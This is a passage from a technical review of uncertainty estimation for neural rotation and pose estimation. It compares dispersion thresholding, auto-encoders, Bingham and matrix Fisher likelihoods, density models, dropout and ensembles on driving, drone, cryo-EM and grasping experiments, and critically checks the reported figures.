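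A more likely meaning is the share of kept images that are clean. This is an inference, but it can be checked against the error figures. By the same arithmetic as before, the network paired with the auto-encoder must have had a mean error of about 1.19° on corrupted images in sequence 00. If 57.4% of the kept images were clean, with an error of 0.16°, and the rest were corrupted, with an error of 1.19°, the mean would be 0.60°, compared with the published 0.61°. The same calculation gives 0.42° for sequence 02 and 0.41° for sequence 05, against published figures of 0.47° and 0.40°. Of these three sequences, the footnote's definition is arithmetically possible for the auto-encoder only on sequence 05, where it would imply a mean error of 0.67°.

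The reported share of clean images among those the auto-encoder kept on sequence 00 is 57.4%, which is lower than its other results imply. It kept 32.0% of the sequence when every image was clean. With a random half corrupted, the clean images it kept should amount to about 16% of the sequence. It kept 19.1% in total, so about 84% of the kept images should be clean. The corresponding estimates for sequences 02 and 05 are 78% and 75%, close to the published values. Perhaps the corrupted images on sequence 00 were not a random half of the drive, or the table contains a mistake.

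The definition of precision makes almost no difference for dispersion thresholding, which rejected at least 97% of the corrupted images on every sequence under either one. If precision is the share of kept pairs that are clean, about 17 corrupted pairs got through on sequence 00, 8 on sequence 02 and 28 on sequence 05. These are potential silent failures, and the mean error over more than a thousand kept pairs gives little indication of how large the worst errors were.

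The definition matters more for the auto-encoder. If the clean share is right, it rejected about 84% of the corrupted images on sequence 00, rather than 57%. But it also rejected about 78% of the clean images in the same test, so it did little better than discarding images at random. Adding a flat black rectangle may have raised the reconstruction error so little because such a rectangle is easy to reproduce.

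The clean share also allows a comparison of the two monitors at equal kept fractions, even though their thresholds differ. Loosening a threshold adds images to the kept set and never removes any. On sequence 00, the corrupted images that the auto-encoder kept made up about 8% of the whole test. If its threshold were loosened until it kept 37.3% of the images, as dispersion thresholding did, those corrupted images would make up at least 22% of the kept set, compared with 1% for dispersion thresholding. The same argument gives at least 6% against 0.5% on sequence 02, and at least 17% against 2.6% on sequence 05. No threshold would therefore have let this auto-encoder match dispersion thresholding on these tests at the same kept fraction.

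However, the auto-encoder may have been a weak one. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (2019) had already improved on earlier auto-encoder methods for driving images by replacing the usual measure of reconstruction error and adding a saliency step, which picks out the parts of an image that matter most to a network. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* applies an auto-encoder to a compressed internal representation instead of to pixels. Either approach might reduce the false alarms caused by foliage and other detail irrelevant to the rotation. The KITTI results are evidence against plain pixel error, but they don't show that dispersion thresholding beats auto-encoders in general.

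### A drone that flies indoors

The drone experiment used a real change in conditions. A small drone flew from outdoors to indoors, which dramatically changed both the lighting and the surroundings. Peretroukhin and colleagues trained a network of the same design as before on outdoor images only, then tested it on images from outdoors, indoors and the transition between them.

The target rotations came from an onboard visual-inertial odometry system, which combines a camera with motion sensors. These targets are estimates with errors, but the researchers considered them good enough because they mainly wanted to study the rejection rule, not to measure accuracy.

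This time, dispersion thresholding performed about as well as the auto-encoder on all three test sets, according to the researchers, who chart the errors without listing the values. Dispersion thresholding still had the advantage of not needing a second network.

Peretroukhin and colleagues attribute the auto-encoder's recovery to splitting the images randomly between training and testing, whereas on KITTI they had held out whole drives. Consecutive frames of drone video are almost identical, so a random split places many test images within a fraction of a second of a training image. The auto-encoder can reproduce these near-copies well, so it accepts them.

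If this explanation is right, the auto-encoder was mostly recognising places it had already seen. That could be adequate for a drone that inspects the same yard every day but useless for a car, which has to treat a new street as ordinary. The outdoor part of the drone test would also have been easy for any monitor. A random split cannot show how many false alarms a monitor would raise on another day or over another field. The whole drives held out in KITTI are better evidence of that.

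Neither experiment tests a natural change of conditions against familiar images from a separate outing, which is the situation a deployed monitor would face. The KITTI experiment divides training and test data realistically but uses an artificial disturbance. The disturbance in the drone data is natural, but the training and test data are divided unrealistically.

### Rivals and conditions left out

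The auto-encoder was the only other monitor in these experiments. Peretroukhin and colleagues left a comparison with a network trained with a Bingham likelihood to future work. They also did not test dropout or an ensemble, the two common ways of getting repeated predictions for one image.

*Deep Probabilistic Regression of Elements of SO(3) using Quaternion Averaging* (Peretroukhin, Wagstaff and Kelly, 2019) had already presented a rival method, a network with several output heads whose disagreement contributes to an estimate of uncertainty. It was used for much the same job on the same dataset, KITTI, to decide how much weight a learned rotation should have when combined with conventional stereo odometry. Richter and Roy had doubted whether dropout and ensembles give accurate uncertainty for inputs very different from the training data, and a comparison with this network in the KITTI test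 could have tested that doubt.

The table also lacks a simpler comparison, in which images are rejected for the six-number network by the length of its raw output. Without it, we can't tell whether the matrix A adds anything to rejection, because almost any score taken from the rotation network itself might outperform the auto-encoder.

The range of conditions was narrow. Black rectangles resemble a sticker or mud on the lens, and a few lines of code could detect large areas of uniform black without any learning. Fog, rain, glare and darkness change an image more subtly and over its whole area. Black may also suit dispersion thresholding especially well. In a network that receives black as zero, blacked-out pixels contribute nothing to the first layer, which could weaken the signal and push the score towards zero. White rectangles would have been a useful control, because a bright patch might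 strengthen the signal.

Finally, the researchers computed errors on recorded images, one pair at a time, and no vehicle acted on the estimates. The results therefore don't show what happens when rejections come in a row. A car that loses a third of its estimates at scattered moments can easily bridge the gaps, but if it lost the same number in one stretch, say while the lens was dirty, it would have to rely on its other sensors throughout. Richter and Roy, by contrast, had connected their monitor to a moving robot with a safe behaviour to fall back on.

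### Later uses of the score

Later researchers have applied the score to new tasks, which does not replicate the car and drone experiments. The most informative case is in cryo-electron microscopy, a structural biology method in which a microscope records very noisy images of many frozen copies of a protein, each in an unknown orientation. Software estimates the orientations and combines the images into a 3D structure, and wrong orientations blur the result.

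Chung (2023, *Cryo-forum*) trained a network to output a version of the matrix A for each image. The training loss used the angular error and the angles between pairs of images, so it did not reward a correct spread, and neither does the chordal loss. Chung then discarded the 25% of test images with scores closest to zero and rebuilt the structure from the rest. The outcome measure is the structure's resolution in ångströms (Å), where smaller values mean finer detail.

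| Images | All kept | Worst 25% removed | With true orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribosome, synthetic | 14.4 Å | 13.1 Å | 11.2 Å |
| Ribosome, real | 17.1 Å | 15.9 Å | 11.5 Å |
| Beta-galactosidase, synthetic | 5.2 Å | 5.2 Å | 5.2 Å |

An established program computed the "true" orientations for the real images. Beta-galactosidase left no room for improvement, since the network's orientations already gave the same resolution as the true ones. In the ribosome tests, discarding a quarter of the images gave a sharper structure. Discarding good images would not normally do that, because averaging fewer images leaves more noise, so the score must have flagged many of the bad orientations. Chung also plotted the scores against the errors on the synthetic images and found that they tended to rise together.

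For beta-galactosidase, Chung used a different statistic, λ₁ − λ₂, which depends only on the smallest of the three gaps between eigenvalues. In principle this avoids a weakness of the sum, because λ₁ − λ₂ is zero whenever two opposite headings fit equally well. In practice, the sum did slightly better on the synthetic ribosome, while λ₁ − λ₂ did slightly better on beta-galactosidase.

These results support using the score to rank errors among noisy images of a familiar protein. They do not test unfamiliar images, because the network was trained and tested on the same molecule each time.

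Sato, Ikeda and Nishiwaki (2022), in *Probabilistic Rotation Representation With an Efficiently Computable Bingham Loss Function*, applied the score to household objects, using a network trained with a Bingham likelihood. The predicted distribution for a mug was narrow when the handle was visible and spread out around the mug's vertical axis when the handle was hidden. In their plot for the mug, scores nearer zero went with larger expected errors. But they calculated the expected error by drawing rotations from the predicted distribution and averaging their distances from the true rotation. A wide distribution raises this average even if its peak is exactly right, so the plot cannot establish that the score predicts the error of the single rotation a robot would use.

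## Networks trained to output a probability distribution over rotations

The chordal loss does not constrain the spread of the predicted distribution, but likelihood training does. The network outputs the parameters of a distribution, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the density that distribution assigns to the true rotation. A narrow distribution gives a low loss if it is centred near the true rotation and a very high loss if it is centred far from it.

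### The Bingham loss

For a Bingham distribution with matrix A, the loss on an image whose true quaternion is q is

L = qᵀAq + ln N(A)

where N(A) is the normalising constant. To see what this loss rewards, suppose the smallest eigenvalue is zero, the other three all equal g, and the predicted rotation is off by an angle θ. The first term is then g sin²(θ/2). The second is roughly −1.5 ln g plus a constant, provided g is large. A larger g means a narrower distribution, which raises the first term and lowers the second. They balance at g = 1.5/sin²(θ/2), which is about 197 for an error of 10° and 50 for an error of 20°. Multiplying A by a constant now changes the loss, so the size of A is no longer arbitrary.

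The normalizing constant N(A), the integral of exp(−qᵀAq) over all unit quaternions, is hard to compute. It depends only on the eigenvalues of A but has no elementary formula, and training needs its value and derivatives for every example. In *Deep Orientation Uncertainty Learning Based on a Bingham Loss*, Gilitschenski, Sahoo and colleagues (2020) report that direct computation takes four evaluations of a hypergeometric function of a matrix, which is slow. They instead computed the integral numerically in advance for a table of eigenvalue gaps and interpolated between the entries during training. They interpolated the logarithm of the constant because interpolating the constant itself can produce a negative value, which has no real logarithm.

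The table also limits how narrow a distribution the network can output. When Gilitschenski and colleagues trained on accurately labelled images of people's heads, the gaps rose to between 497 and 499, about the largest in the table. Gaps of that size correspond to an expected error of 5.7°, which roughly matched the real errors on heads. A driving network with errors of 0.17° between images would need gaps of nearly 600,000.

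A 2022 method from Sato and colleagues avoids the table by replacing the integral with a weighted sum, which has 402 terms in their implementation. Similar sums give the derivatives. They used the resulting loss in PoseCNN, an established pose network for household objects. The modified network's most probable rotation was about as accurate overall as the original network's quaternion.

### Bowls, blocks and bathtubs

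*Probabilistic orientation estimation with matrix Fisher distributions* (Mohlin, Bianchi and Sullivan, 2020) uses rotation matrices instead of quaternions. The matrix Fisher density is

p(R) = exp(tr(FᵀR)) / a(F)

where F can be any 3×3 matrix and a(F) is the normalising constant. The nine outputs need no constraints, and the loss is convex in them, so for any single example it has no false minima. Each entry of a rotation matrix is a quadratic expression in the quaternion, which makes this the Bingham family in different notation, with an equally awkward constant. Mohlin and colleagues approximated it by fitting simple curves.

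They also made one term of the loss 5% larger than the mathematics requires, to keep training stable. If that term is ln a(F), as seems likely, the loss stops rewarding narrower distributions once the standard deviation reaches about 12° per axis, even for a network that makes no errors. By comparison, the median error on rendered sofas was 4°. Anyone reading the spread in degrees would have to correct for this adjustment.

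A distribution from this family can have a single peak or form a ring of equally likely rotations. A ring suits a plain bowl that could be at any angle about its vertical axis. The distribution cannot have several separate peaks. This probably explains why the network of Mohlin and colleagues had a median error of 89° on bathtubs, which look very similar from several viewpoints.

Non-parametric methods avoid the restriction by scoring many candidate rotations separately. *Learning Orientation Distributions for Object Pose Estimation* (Okorn, Xu and colleagues, 2020) rendered each object at a grid of rotations and trained a network to compare the camera image with every rendering. The normalised scores form a histogram over rotations. For a wooden block, the histogram had eight peaks, one for each rotation that leaves the block's shape unchanged, and for a bowl it formed the full ring, though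 nobody had labelled either object as symmetric. *Object Pose Distribution Estimation for Determining Revolution and Reflection Uncertainty* (2025) similarly scores sampled rotations of a 3D point cloud, but needs an initial pose estimate from another method.

Okorn and colleagues compared their histogram with a simplified Bingham distribution whose three gaps are equal, so it can form a peak but not a ring. They attached both to features from PoseCNN and from DenseFusion, a network that also uses depth. The table gives the mean log density at the true rotation. A uniform distribution would score −2.29.

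| Distribution | Features | Non-symmetric objects | Symmetric objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Bingham | DenseFusion | 2.80 | −3.81 |
| Simplified Bingham | PoseCNN | 1.91 | −8.82 |
| Histogram | DenseFusion | 1.18 | −5.54 |
| Histogram | PoseCNN | 2.17 | −0.52 |

On symmetric objects, three of the four combinations did worse than the uniform distribution because they assigned high probability to wrong orientations. A robot would have been better off treating all orientations as equally likely.

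### What the width means on familiar images

When a network cannot distinguish between several training images, it has to output the same distribution for all of them, and the best such distribution covers all their true rotations. This explains the wide distribution that Sato and colleagues obtained for a mug with its handle hidden. They found the same effect in their 2023 experiments with point clouds of aeroplanes. When most of the 100 sampled points lay on the fuselage, the distribution was spread over a wide range of roll angles, because roll is revealed by the wings.

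The 2022 paper interprets the mug's wide distribution both as low confidence, which it calls epistemic uncertainty, and as rotational symmetry, which it calls aleatoric uncertainty. Only the aleatoric label fits, because more training images would not reveal a hidden handle.

Gilitschenski and colleagues tested whether the learned width is correct by rotating the labels of their head images by random amounts drawn from known Bingham distributions, then training on the altered labels. When the noise had gaps of 20, the network learned gaps of 19. With gaps of 300, it learned gaps between 295 and 303 on one of their two datasets. But actual errors on that dataset were larger than the predicted distributions implied, at 40° rather than 31° for the heavier noise and 11° rather than 7° for the lighter. The researchers describe such overconfidence as typical of probabilistic deep learning.

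A distribution that is somewhat too narrow can still rank estimates well enough to reject the worst ones. Okorn and colleagues rejected the pose estimator's answer when the predicted distribution gave it a low density. For non-symmetric objects, rejecting 30% of the estimates using the simplified Bingham distribution with DenseFusion features reduced the mean error from 21.7° to 12.5°, so the rejected estimates had a mean error of about 43°. With the histogram and PoseCNN features, rejecting 71% of the estimates was necessary to reduce the mean error from 25.4° to 12.7°. The test images showed the same 21 objects as the training videos.

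### What the loss leaves free on unfamiliar images

The likelihood loss is a sum over training images, so if none of them contain fog, the loss doesn't depend on the network's output for an image of a foggy street. Two networks can therefore have the same training loss even if, for the foggy image, one predicts a distribution with a spread of 2° and the other predicts one with a spread of 90°.

The design of the network may determine which of these happens. Kang and colleagues found that outputs on unfamiliar inputs tend towards the best constant answer. For a network that learned rotations and widths together, that answer is a distribution covering all the training rotations. Drifting towards it would make the output more uncertain on unfamiliar images, as a monitor needs. Some designers instead freeze a finished pose network and train an add-on to predict only the width. The best constant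 width is then close to the average training error. If that error was 2°, the add-on would drift towards predicting 2° accuracy on unfamiliar images. Kang and colleagues did not test this case, but extending their finding to it gives a reason to be wary of such add-ons.

Okorn and colleagues measured the effect of inaccurate object masks, which DenseFusion needs to identify the object's pixels. When they replaced the true masks with another network's estimates, the histogram's mean log density fell from 1.97 to 1.18 on non-symmetric objects and from −0.18 to −5.54 on symmetric ones. The drop on symmetric objects corresponds to a density at the true rotation about 210 times lower. If the distribution had widened to reflect the bad masks, its score would have approached the uniform distribution's −2.29. It fell far below that, so the histogram stayed confident as its answers got worse.

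### A drone that weighs its pose estimates

Jantos, Weiss and Steinbrener (2025), in *Aleatoric Uncertainty from AI-based 6D Object Pose Predictors for Object-relative State Estimation*, used an add-on of this kind on a drone that inspects power poles. Their pose network, PoET, estimates the position and orientation of each insulator relative to the camera. They froze it and trained two small networks to predict a variance σ² for each of the three position and three rotation components. If a component's error is e, its loss is

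½(e²/σ² + ln σ²)

which is smallest when σ² = e². The small networks thus learn to predict PoET's squared errors. They added only 0.6% to the processing time, which was about 107 milliseconds per image.

An extended Kalman filter combines these poses with data from the drone's motion sensors, giving less weight to poses with higher variance. Engineers usually set one fixed variance from validation errors or by hand. Jantos and colleagues compared using a fixed variance with using the predicted variances. They then added a rule that, at each update, switches the anchor (the insulator to which the filter ties its map) to the insulator with the lowest predicted variance. The table gives the root mean square position error, averaged over flights.

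| Flights | Fixed variance | Predicted variance | Predicted variance with anchor switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five simulated | 0.140 m | 0.141 m | 0.126 m |
| Seven real | 0.172 m | 0.179 m | 0.146 m |

Using the predicted variances alone avoided tuning but did not improve the position estimate, and made it slightly worse on the real flights. Anchor switching did improve the estimate, and it only requires the variances to rank the insulators correctly. On one of the seven real flights, however, switching raised the error from 0.167 to 0.180 metres.

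Jantos and colleagues tested rejection only in simulation, on flights around household objects. With predicted variances and a rejection threshold, the mean position error fell from 0.425 to 0.311 metres and the mean orientation error from 25.5° to 11.7°. The baseline had neither feature, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rejection. The predicted variance of the mug's rotation rose when its handle was not clearly visible, which suggests why rejection might help. However, for one component of that rotation, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 23% of the time.

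According to the printed formula, each of these intervals extends 0.82 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so it should contain the truth 59% of the time if the predicted Gaussian distribution is correct. For the insulators, most of the intervals contained the truth at least 93% of the time. Either the formula contains a misprint and the calibration may be good, or most of the predicted standard deviations were at least about twice as large as they should have been.

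The researchers left out epistemic uncertainty because they could generate enough synthetic images to cover every orientation of the object, and because running the network several times per image would be too slow on a drone. Covering every orientation doesn't address other unfamiliar inputs, such as ice on an insulator. The images from real flights differed from the synthetic training images, but every flight followed the same arc around a pole at a fixed distance, so the flights provide little evidence of how the network would perform in stranger conditions.

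### Adding uncertainty to a finished keypoint network

In aviation, changing a network that has already passed its tests can mean repeating them. In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) therefore add uncertainty estimates to YOLO-Pose models without changing their predictions. These models find several objects and their keypoints in a single pass. The add-on predicts a 2×2 covariance matrix for each keypoint, which describes an ellipse around the predicted location. Its training loss is the two-dimensional version of the one Jantos and colleagues used. Because errors tend to be larger on new images than on the training images, they then use a separate set of images to set one correction factor for each type of keypoint, such as the left knee.

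Klushyn and colleagues tested this on images of people from COCO, a standard photograph collection. They discarded keypoints whose ellipses were large relative to the person, using a threshold that kept 83–84% of keypoints. This removed many knees and ankles that the network had placed on the wrong leg. They also scored how well the ellipses ranked correct keypoints above incorrect ones. For the smaller of two versions of one model, the ellipses scored 0.935, compared with 0.913 for the model's existing visibility score and 0.791 for a random ranking. The visibility score alone therefore provided most of the improvement over random ranking.

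These tests counted only detections that already matched a person reasonably well, so they did not cover skeletons in entirely the wrong place. The aircraft-landing tests included a harder case, an approach in fog that differed from the training data. The model failed in several frames, and the ellipses did not consistently indicate these failures. A correction factor cannot fix this because it enlarges the ellipses in clear and foggy frames alike. Klushyn and colleagues conclude that a safety-critical system needs a separate check for changed conditions.

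### The density of the image itself

All the distributions so far describe the rotation given the image, written p(R|x). Checking for unfamiliar images requires p(x), the density of the image, and the width of p(R|x) does not reliably indicate it. A network trained on mugs may give a wide distribution over rotations for an ordinary image of a mug with its handle hidden, and a narrow one for a teapot, which it was not trained on.

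*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Absolute Pose Regression* (2025) uses the likelihood of the image as a measure of epistemic uncertainty for networks that locate a camera. The paper tests whether images with lower likelihoods have larger pose errors, using a rank correlation that reaches +1 when the two orderings agree perfectly. This is a sensible test for a rejection score, but it cannot show that the score isolates epistemic uncertainty, because a blurred image can have a large error even when blur was common in training.

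A normalising flow is a network that can calculate an image's density exactly under the model it has learned. It converts the image x into a list z of equally many numbers through steps that it can also run backwards. Then

ln p(x) = ln p(z) + ln |det J|

where p(z) is usually a standard Gaussian density and J contains the slopes of the conversion at x. The determinant accounts for how much the conversion stretches or compresses the space around the image. Training raises the density of the training images, and a monitor can then reject any new image whose density is below, say, that of 99% of them.

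Unfamiliar images can receive high densities. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a flow on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles. The flow gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to those of animals and vehicles, so a monitor that rejected low-density images would have accepted the house numbers.

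The image with the highest probability density need not be a common one. Suppose the training images are pure Gaussian noise, with 10,000 independent pixels that each have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The densest image is uniform grey, with every pixel at zero. Its log density is about 5,000 higher than that of a typical training image, yet the noise will practically never produce it. Smooth images can also have unusually high densities under models trained on real photographs. Fog, darkness and a lens cap all remove detail, so a density monitor on a robot might rate the view through a covered lens as more familiar than a clear view.

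Rejecting inputs with unusually high or low densities would exclude images taken with the lens cap on, but it could still accept an unfamiliar scene with an ordinary amount of detail, because its density could fall in the normal range.

A robot can try to get a better image instead of rejecting a doubtful one. Okorn and colleagues suggest moving the camera to a new viewpoint before acting, or asking a person for help. The robot could also photograph the same view at several exposures and keep the image with the best score. Image density would be a risky score to use, since the image with the highest density might be the darkest.

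## Repeated predictions: dropout and ensembles in relocalisation and grasping

Training networks on the same labels makes their predictions similar for the training images, but their predictions for unfamiliar images may differ. A monitor can therefore collect several predictions for one image and reject the image when they differ widely.

The predictions can come from separately trained networks. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) defines a deep ensemble as a set of networks trained on the same data with different random seeds, so that they start from different weights. A design that needs fewer resources gives one network several output heads, small groups of final layers that each compute a pose from the same features. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero, needs fewer still. Engineers normally use it only in training, to stop the network relying too heavily on a few units. If they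 leave it on afterwards, each pass uses a different random subset of the units and gives a slightly different pose.

### Averaging rotations and measuring their spread

Suppose three predictions put a drone's heading at 10°, 14° and 30°. As quaternions they are (0.996, 0, 0, 0.087), (0.993, 0, 0, 0.122) and (0.966, 0, 0, 0.259). Peretroukhin, Wagstaff and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Regression of Rotations using Quaternion Averaging and a Deep Multi-Headed Network*, average H such predictions by adding them and dividing by the length of the sum:

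q̄ = (q₁ + … + q_H) / ‖q₁ + … + q_H‖

Here the sum is (2.955, 0, 0, 0.468), its length is 2.99, and the average is (0.988, 0, 0, 0.156), a heading of 18°. The signs have to match before the quaternions are added. If the third network had returned −q for the same 30° heading, the formula would give −5.6°, which is outside the range of the three predictions.

To measure the spread, take the rotation that leads from the average to each prediction and write it as a vector φ, whose direction is the axis and whose length is the angle. The covariance matrix is

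Σ = (φ₁φ₁ᵀ + … + φ_Hφ_Hᵀ) / (H − 1)

In the example, the vectors lie along the vertical axis, with components of −8°, −4° and 12°. The vertical entry of Σ is (64 + 16 + 144)/2 = 112 square degrees, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 10.6°. The other entries are zero because the predictions differ only in heading. A monitor can compare the trace of Σ with a threshold.

The formula for the average holds only if every prediction is within 90° of the average. Predicted headings of 0° and 180° average to 90°, which is far from both, so the robot should ignore the average and use the spread to reject the image.

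Symmetric objects cause the opposite problem. A plain box looks the same after a half-turn, so two correct predictions can differ by 180°. Wursthorn, Hillemann and Ulrich (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Deep Ensembles for 6D Object Pose Estimation*, take the highest-scoring prediction as a reference and use the object's known symmetries to align the others with it before measuring the spread.

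### Dropout in camera relocalisation

PoseNet was built for relocalisation, which means finding a camera's pose in a known place from a single image. In *Modelling Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Camera Relocalization*, Kendall and Cipolla (2015) ran PoseNet repeatedly with half of the units in its dropout layers switched off at random. They used the average of the predictions as the pose and the trace of their covariance as the uncertainty, separately for position and rotation. Averaging also improved accuracy outdoors, where the mean of the scenes' median errors fell from 2.40 to 1.96 metres and from 6.8° to 6.0°.

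To test the score on unfamiliar places, they trained one network per place and gave every test image to all of the networks. The networks' uncertainties had different scales, so they converted each uncertainty to a percentile of the same network's uncertainties on test images of its own place. The network trained on the place in the image should then have the lowest percentile. It did for about 78% of images of four outdoor landmarks (25% by chance) and 52% of images of seven indoor scenes (14% by chance).

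The score clearly contains information about familiarity. But for more than a fifth of the outdoor images, a network that had not been trained on the building was more certain, relative to its own usual level, than the network that had. The test also compared networks without a fixed threshold, whereas a deployed robot has only one network and needs such a threshold.

A later retest, *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Absolute Pose Regression*, was less favourable. It applied the dropout method with 100 passes to 18 scenes, using a newer network. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error averaged only 0.12, for both position and rotation. It was high at King's College (0.64 for position and 0.76 for rotation) but negative at another Cambridge landmark, a shop façade. The hardest test used a route that only partly overlapped the training route, in very different light. The median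 errors were 23 metres and 61°, and the correlations were 0.10 and 0.03. The paper's own method, based on the likelihood of the image, had correlations of 0.62 and 0.52 on the same test.

One reason for dropout's weakness can be read from the arithmetic of the last layer. If an output is a weighted sum of features γ₁, …, γₙ with weights w₁, …, wₙ, and dropout at a rate of one half acts on the features, the variance of the output is

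(w₁γ₁)² + … + (wₙγₙ)²

The formula depends on the size of the features, not on how many similar images were in the training set. Where features get smaller on unfamiliar inputs, as Kang and colleagues observed, this part of the dropout spread also shrinks, and the network looks more certain as the image becomes less familiar.

Small experiments show such failures. When Peretroukhin and colleagues fitted networks to a one-dimensional curve, dropout was typically overconfident away from the training points, and its uncertainty could collapse there. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, compared dropout with Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks and found that dropout failed to capture the increase in uncertainty beyond the training data and in gaps within it.

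Recent systems still use dropout. In *Implicit Virtual Leader* (2026), robots estimate their poses relative to one another with 30 dropout passes and keep the spread of those estimates separate from a learned variance. *Event-RGB Fusion for Spacecraft Pose Estimation Under Harsh Lighting* (2025) uses dropout to choose between an ordinary camera and an event camera, which records changes in brightness. When the two give conflicting landmark positions, the system uses the position from the camera with the smaller spread. The spread only has to rank two sources, which is easier than setting a threshold for rejection.

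### One network with 25 heads

HydraNet (Peretroukhin et al., 2019) has a shared body and 25 heads that each output a quaternion. These heads train on the same examples but start from different random weights. Another head learns to predict a covariance through a likelihood loss. The spread of the 25 predictions is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, and HydraNet adds it to the learned covariance.

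In simulation, a virtual camera viewed a flat grid of 36 points from positions on a hemisphere, and the network received the points' image coordinates. The researchers trained it on views up to 60° from the vertical and tested it on views up to 80°. The heads' predictions spread out as intended on views beyond 60°, where the errors also grew.

On real driving images from KITTI, HydraNet's heads made nearly identical predictions. The total uncertainty rose when the car turned, which is when the largest errors occurred, but nearly all of that uncertainty came from the learned covariance. Combining HydraNet's rotations with conventional stereo odometry cut the mean position error on sequence 00 from 27.9 to 9.9 metres, but differences between the heads can have contributed little to that improvement.

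Small disagreement between the heads may be appropriate here, since the test streets resembled the training streets. Peretroukhin and colleagues suspected that images vary in a more constrained way than lists of point coordinates, but left the question open. The shared body may also reduce disagreement. If it turns an unfamiliar image into features resembling those of a familiar one, all 25 heads receive the same misleading features and are likely to make similar predictions.

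### Two networks and a robot arm

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Object Pose Estimation*, avoided special training altogether by comparing two or three existing pose networks. They measured disagreement as the average distance between the object's points under two poses, known as ADD:

ADD(p₁, p₂) = average over points x of ‖(R₁x + T₁) − (R₂x + T₂)‖

where R and T are the rotation and translation of each pose. If two poses differ only by a 2 cm shift, the ADD is 2 cm. A rotation counts by how far it moves the surface. Turning a bottle 10° about its long axis moves a point 3 cm from that axis by 0.5 cm, while tipping it 10° about its centre moves a point 10 cm above the centre by 1.7 cm. With three networks, the score is the mean over the three pairs, so distances of 1, 4 and 5 cm give 3.3 cm.

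The networks were versions of DOPE, a keypoint network with a PnP solver, all trained only on synthetic images. On real photographs of 28 toy groceries, the ADD between the poses predicted by two of the networks had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the basic version's error. The correlation was 0.26 for the basic version's own confidence score and 0.45 for a method that samples keypoint positions around the heatmap peaks and solves for a pose each time.

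In the grasping test, a robot arm photographed a cluttered table from six viewpoints, chose the view with the lowest uncertainty and grasped the object using the basic network's pose estimate from that view. Shi and colleagues ran 20 trials of each method, five for each of four objects.

| Outcome, out of 20 | Network's own confidence | Sampled keypoints | Disagreement between two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
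| Stable grasp | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| Object slipped away | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Gripper missed the object | 11 | 10 | 0 |

This is the source of the often-quoted rise from 35% to 90%, though the paper's introduction swaps the two baseline figures. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but with 20 trials the true success rate behind the 90% figure could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

The robot never declined to grasp. It used the view with the least disagreement between networks, and would have done so even if disagreement had been high in all six views. The experiment therefore supports using disagreement to choose between views, but does not test rejection. In simulated sequences of 45 views, the view with the least disagreement had an average error of 3.5 cm with the basic network, compared with 4.9 and 5.6 cm for the other two methods. The best available view had an error of only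 1.0 cm.

### Declining to grasp

Quentin and Goehring (2024), in *MaskVal*, tested rejection on an industrial robot that takes car antennas and door handles from a conveyor belt. They trained two copies of one pose network on different synthetic images and set a threshold on the disagreement between the two copies so that, on synthetic test images, 99% of the accepted poses were within 15 mm. If the disagreement was moderately above the threshold, the robot moved to a better viewpoint and took another picture. If it was high, the robot kept searching.

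They compared this with a simpler check, MaskVal, which uses the object mask that their pose network already needs and another network supplies. MaskVal draws the object's outline at the estimated pose and measures how well the outline overlaps that mask. They tested each check on 40 parts of each type, but used fewer parts in the runs without a check. In the table, precision is the share of attempts that ended without a collision or a misplaced part, and recall falls with each part still on the belt when time ran out.

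| Part | Check | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna | None | 90.0% | 82.5% |
| Antenna | Two networks | 96.0% | 50.0% |
| Antenna | Mask overlap | 97.5% | 100% |
| Handle | None | 61.4% | 50.0% |
| Handle | Two networks | 100% | 70.0% |
| Handle | Mask overlap | 100% | 72.5% |

With handles, both checks also raised recall, because the unchecked robot wasted time. Quentin and Goehring saw it reach repeatedly into empty space. With antennas, which are shiny and have few distinctive features, the two-network check left half of the parts on the belt. Quentin and Goehring argue that a comparison works well only if the second prediction is good, because the robot rejects a usable pose when the second network is wrong and the first is right. Finding an object's outline is easier than estimating its pose, so an outline may be a more reliable second prediction.

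A single distance also doesn't show the direction in which the predictions differ. Joyce, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Uncertainty for Robotic Grasping based on RGB Perception*, found that position errors predicted failed grasps better than rotation errors did, and that at least 80% of the position error lay along the camera's line of sight. They therefore used a principal pose network to guide the grasp, and recorded how each of two supporting networks' estimates differed from the principal's in three position and three rotation components. A small network uses these 12 differences to predict whether the grasp will succeed, so the robot can decline a grasp that is predicted to fail.

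The pose estimates came from real photographs, with 3,152 object-image pairs, and the grasps took place in a physics simulator. The table gives the share of outcomes predicted correctly, averaged over objects and choices of principal. The top row is calculated from the success rates that Joyce and colleagues report.

| Prediction from | Two-finger gripper | Adaptive hand |
|---|---|---|
| The object's usual outcome, ignoring the image | 75% | 80% |
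| A threshold on average ADD | 80% | 86% |
| A small network for each object | 85% | 89% |
| One small network for all objects | 89% | 91% |

The ADD threshold, modelled on Shi and colleagues' method, was only five or six points better than ignoring the image. The learned predictors did better, but their figures are somewhat optimistic because Joyce and colleagues chose the final version of each network by its accuracy on the test set. They also dropped every image in which any of the three pose networks failed to detect the object, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

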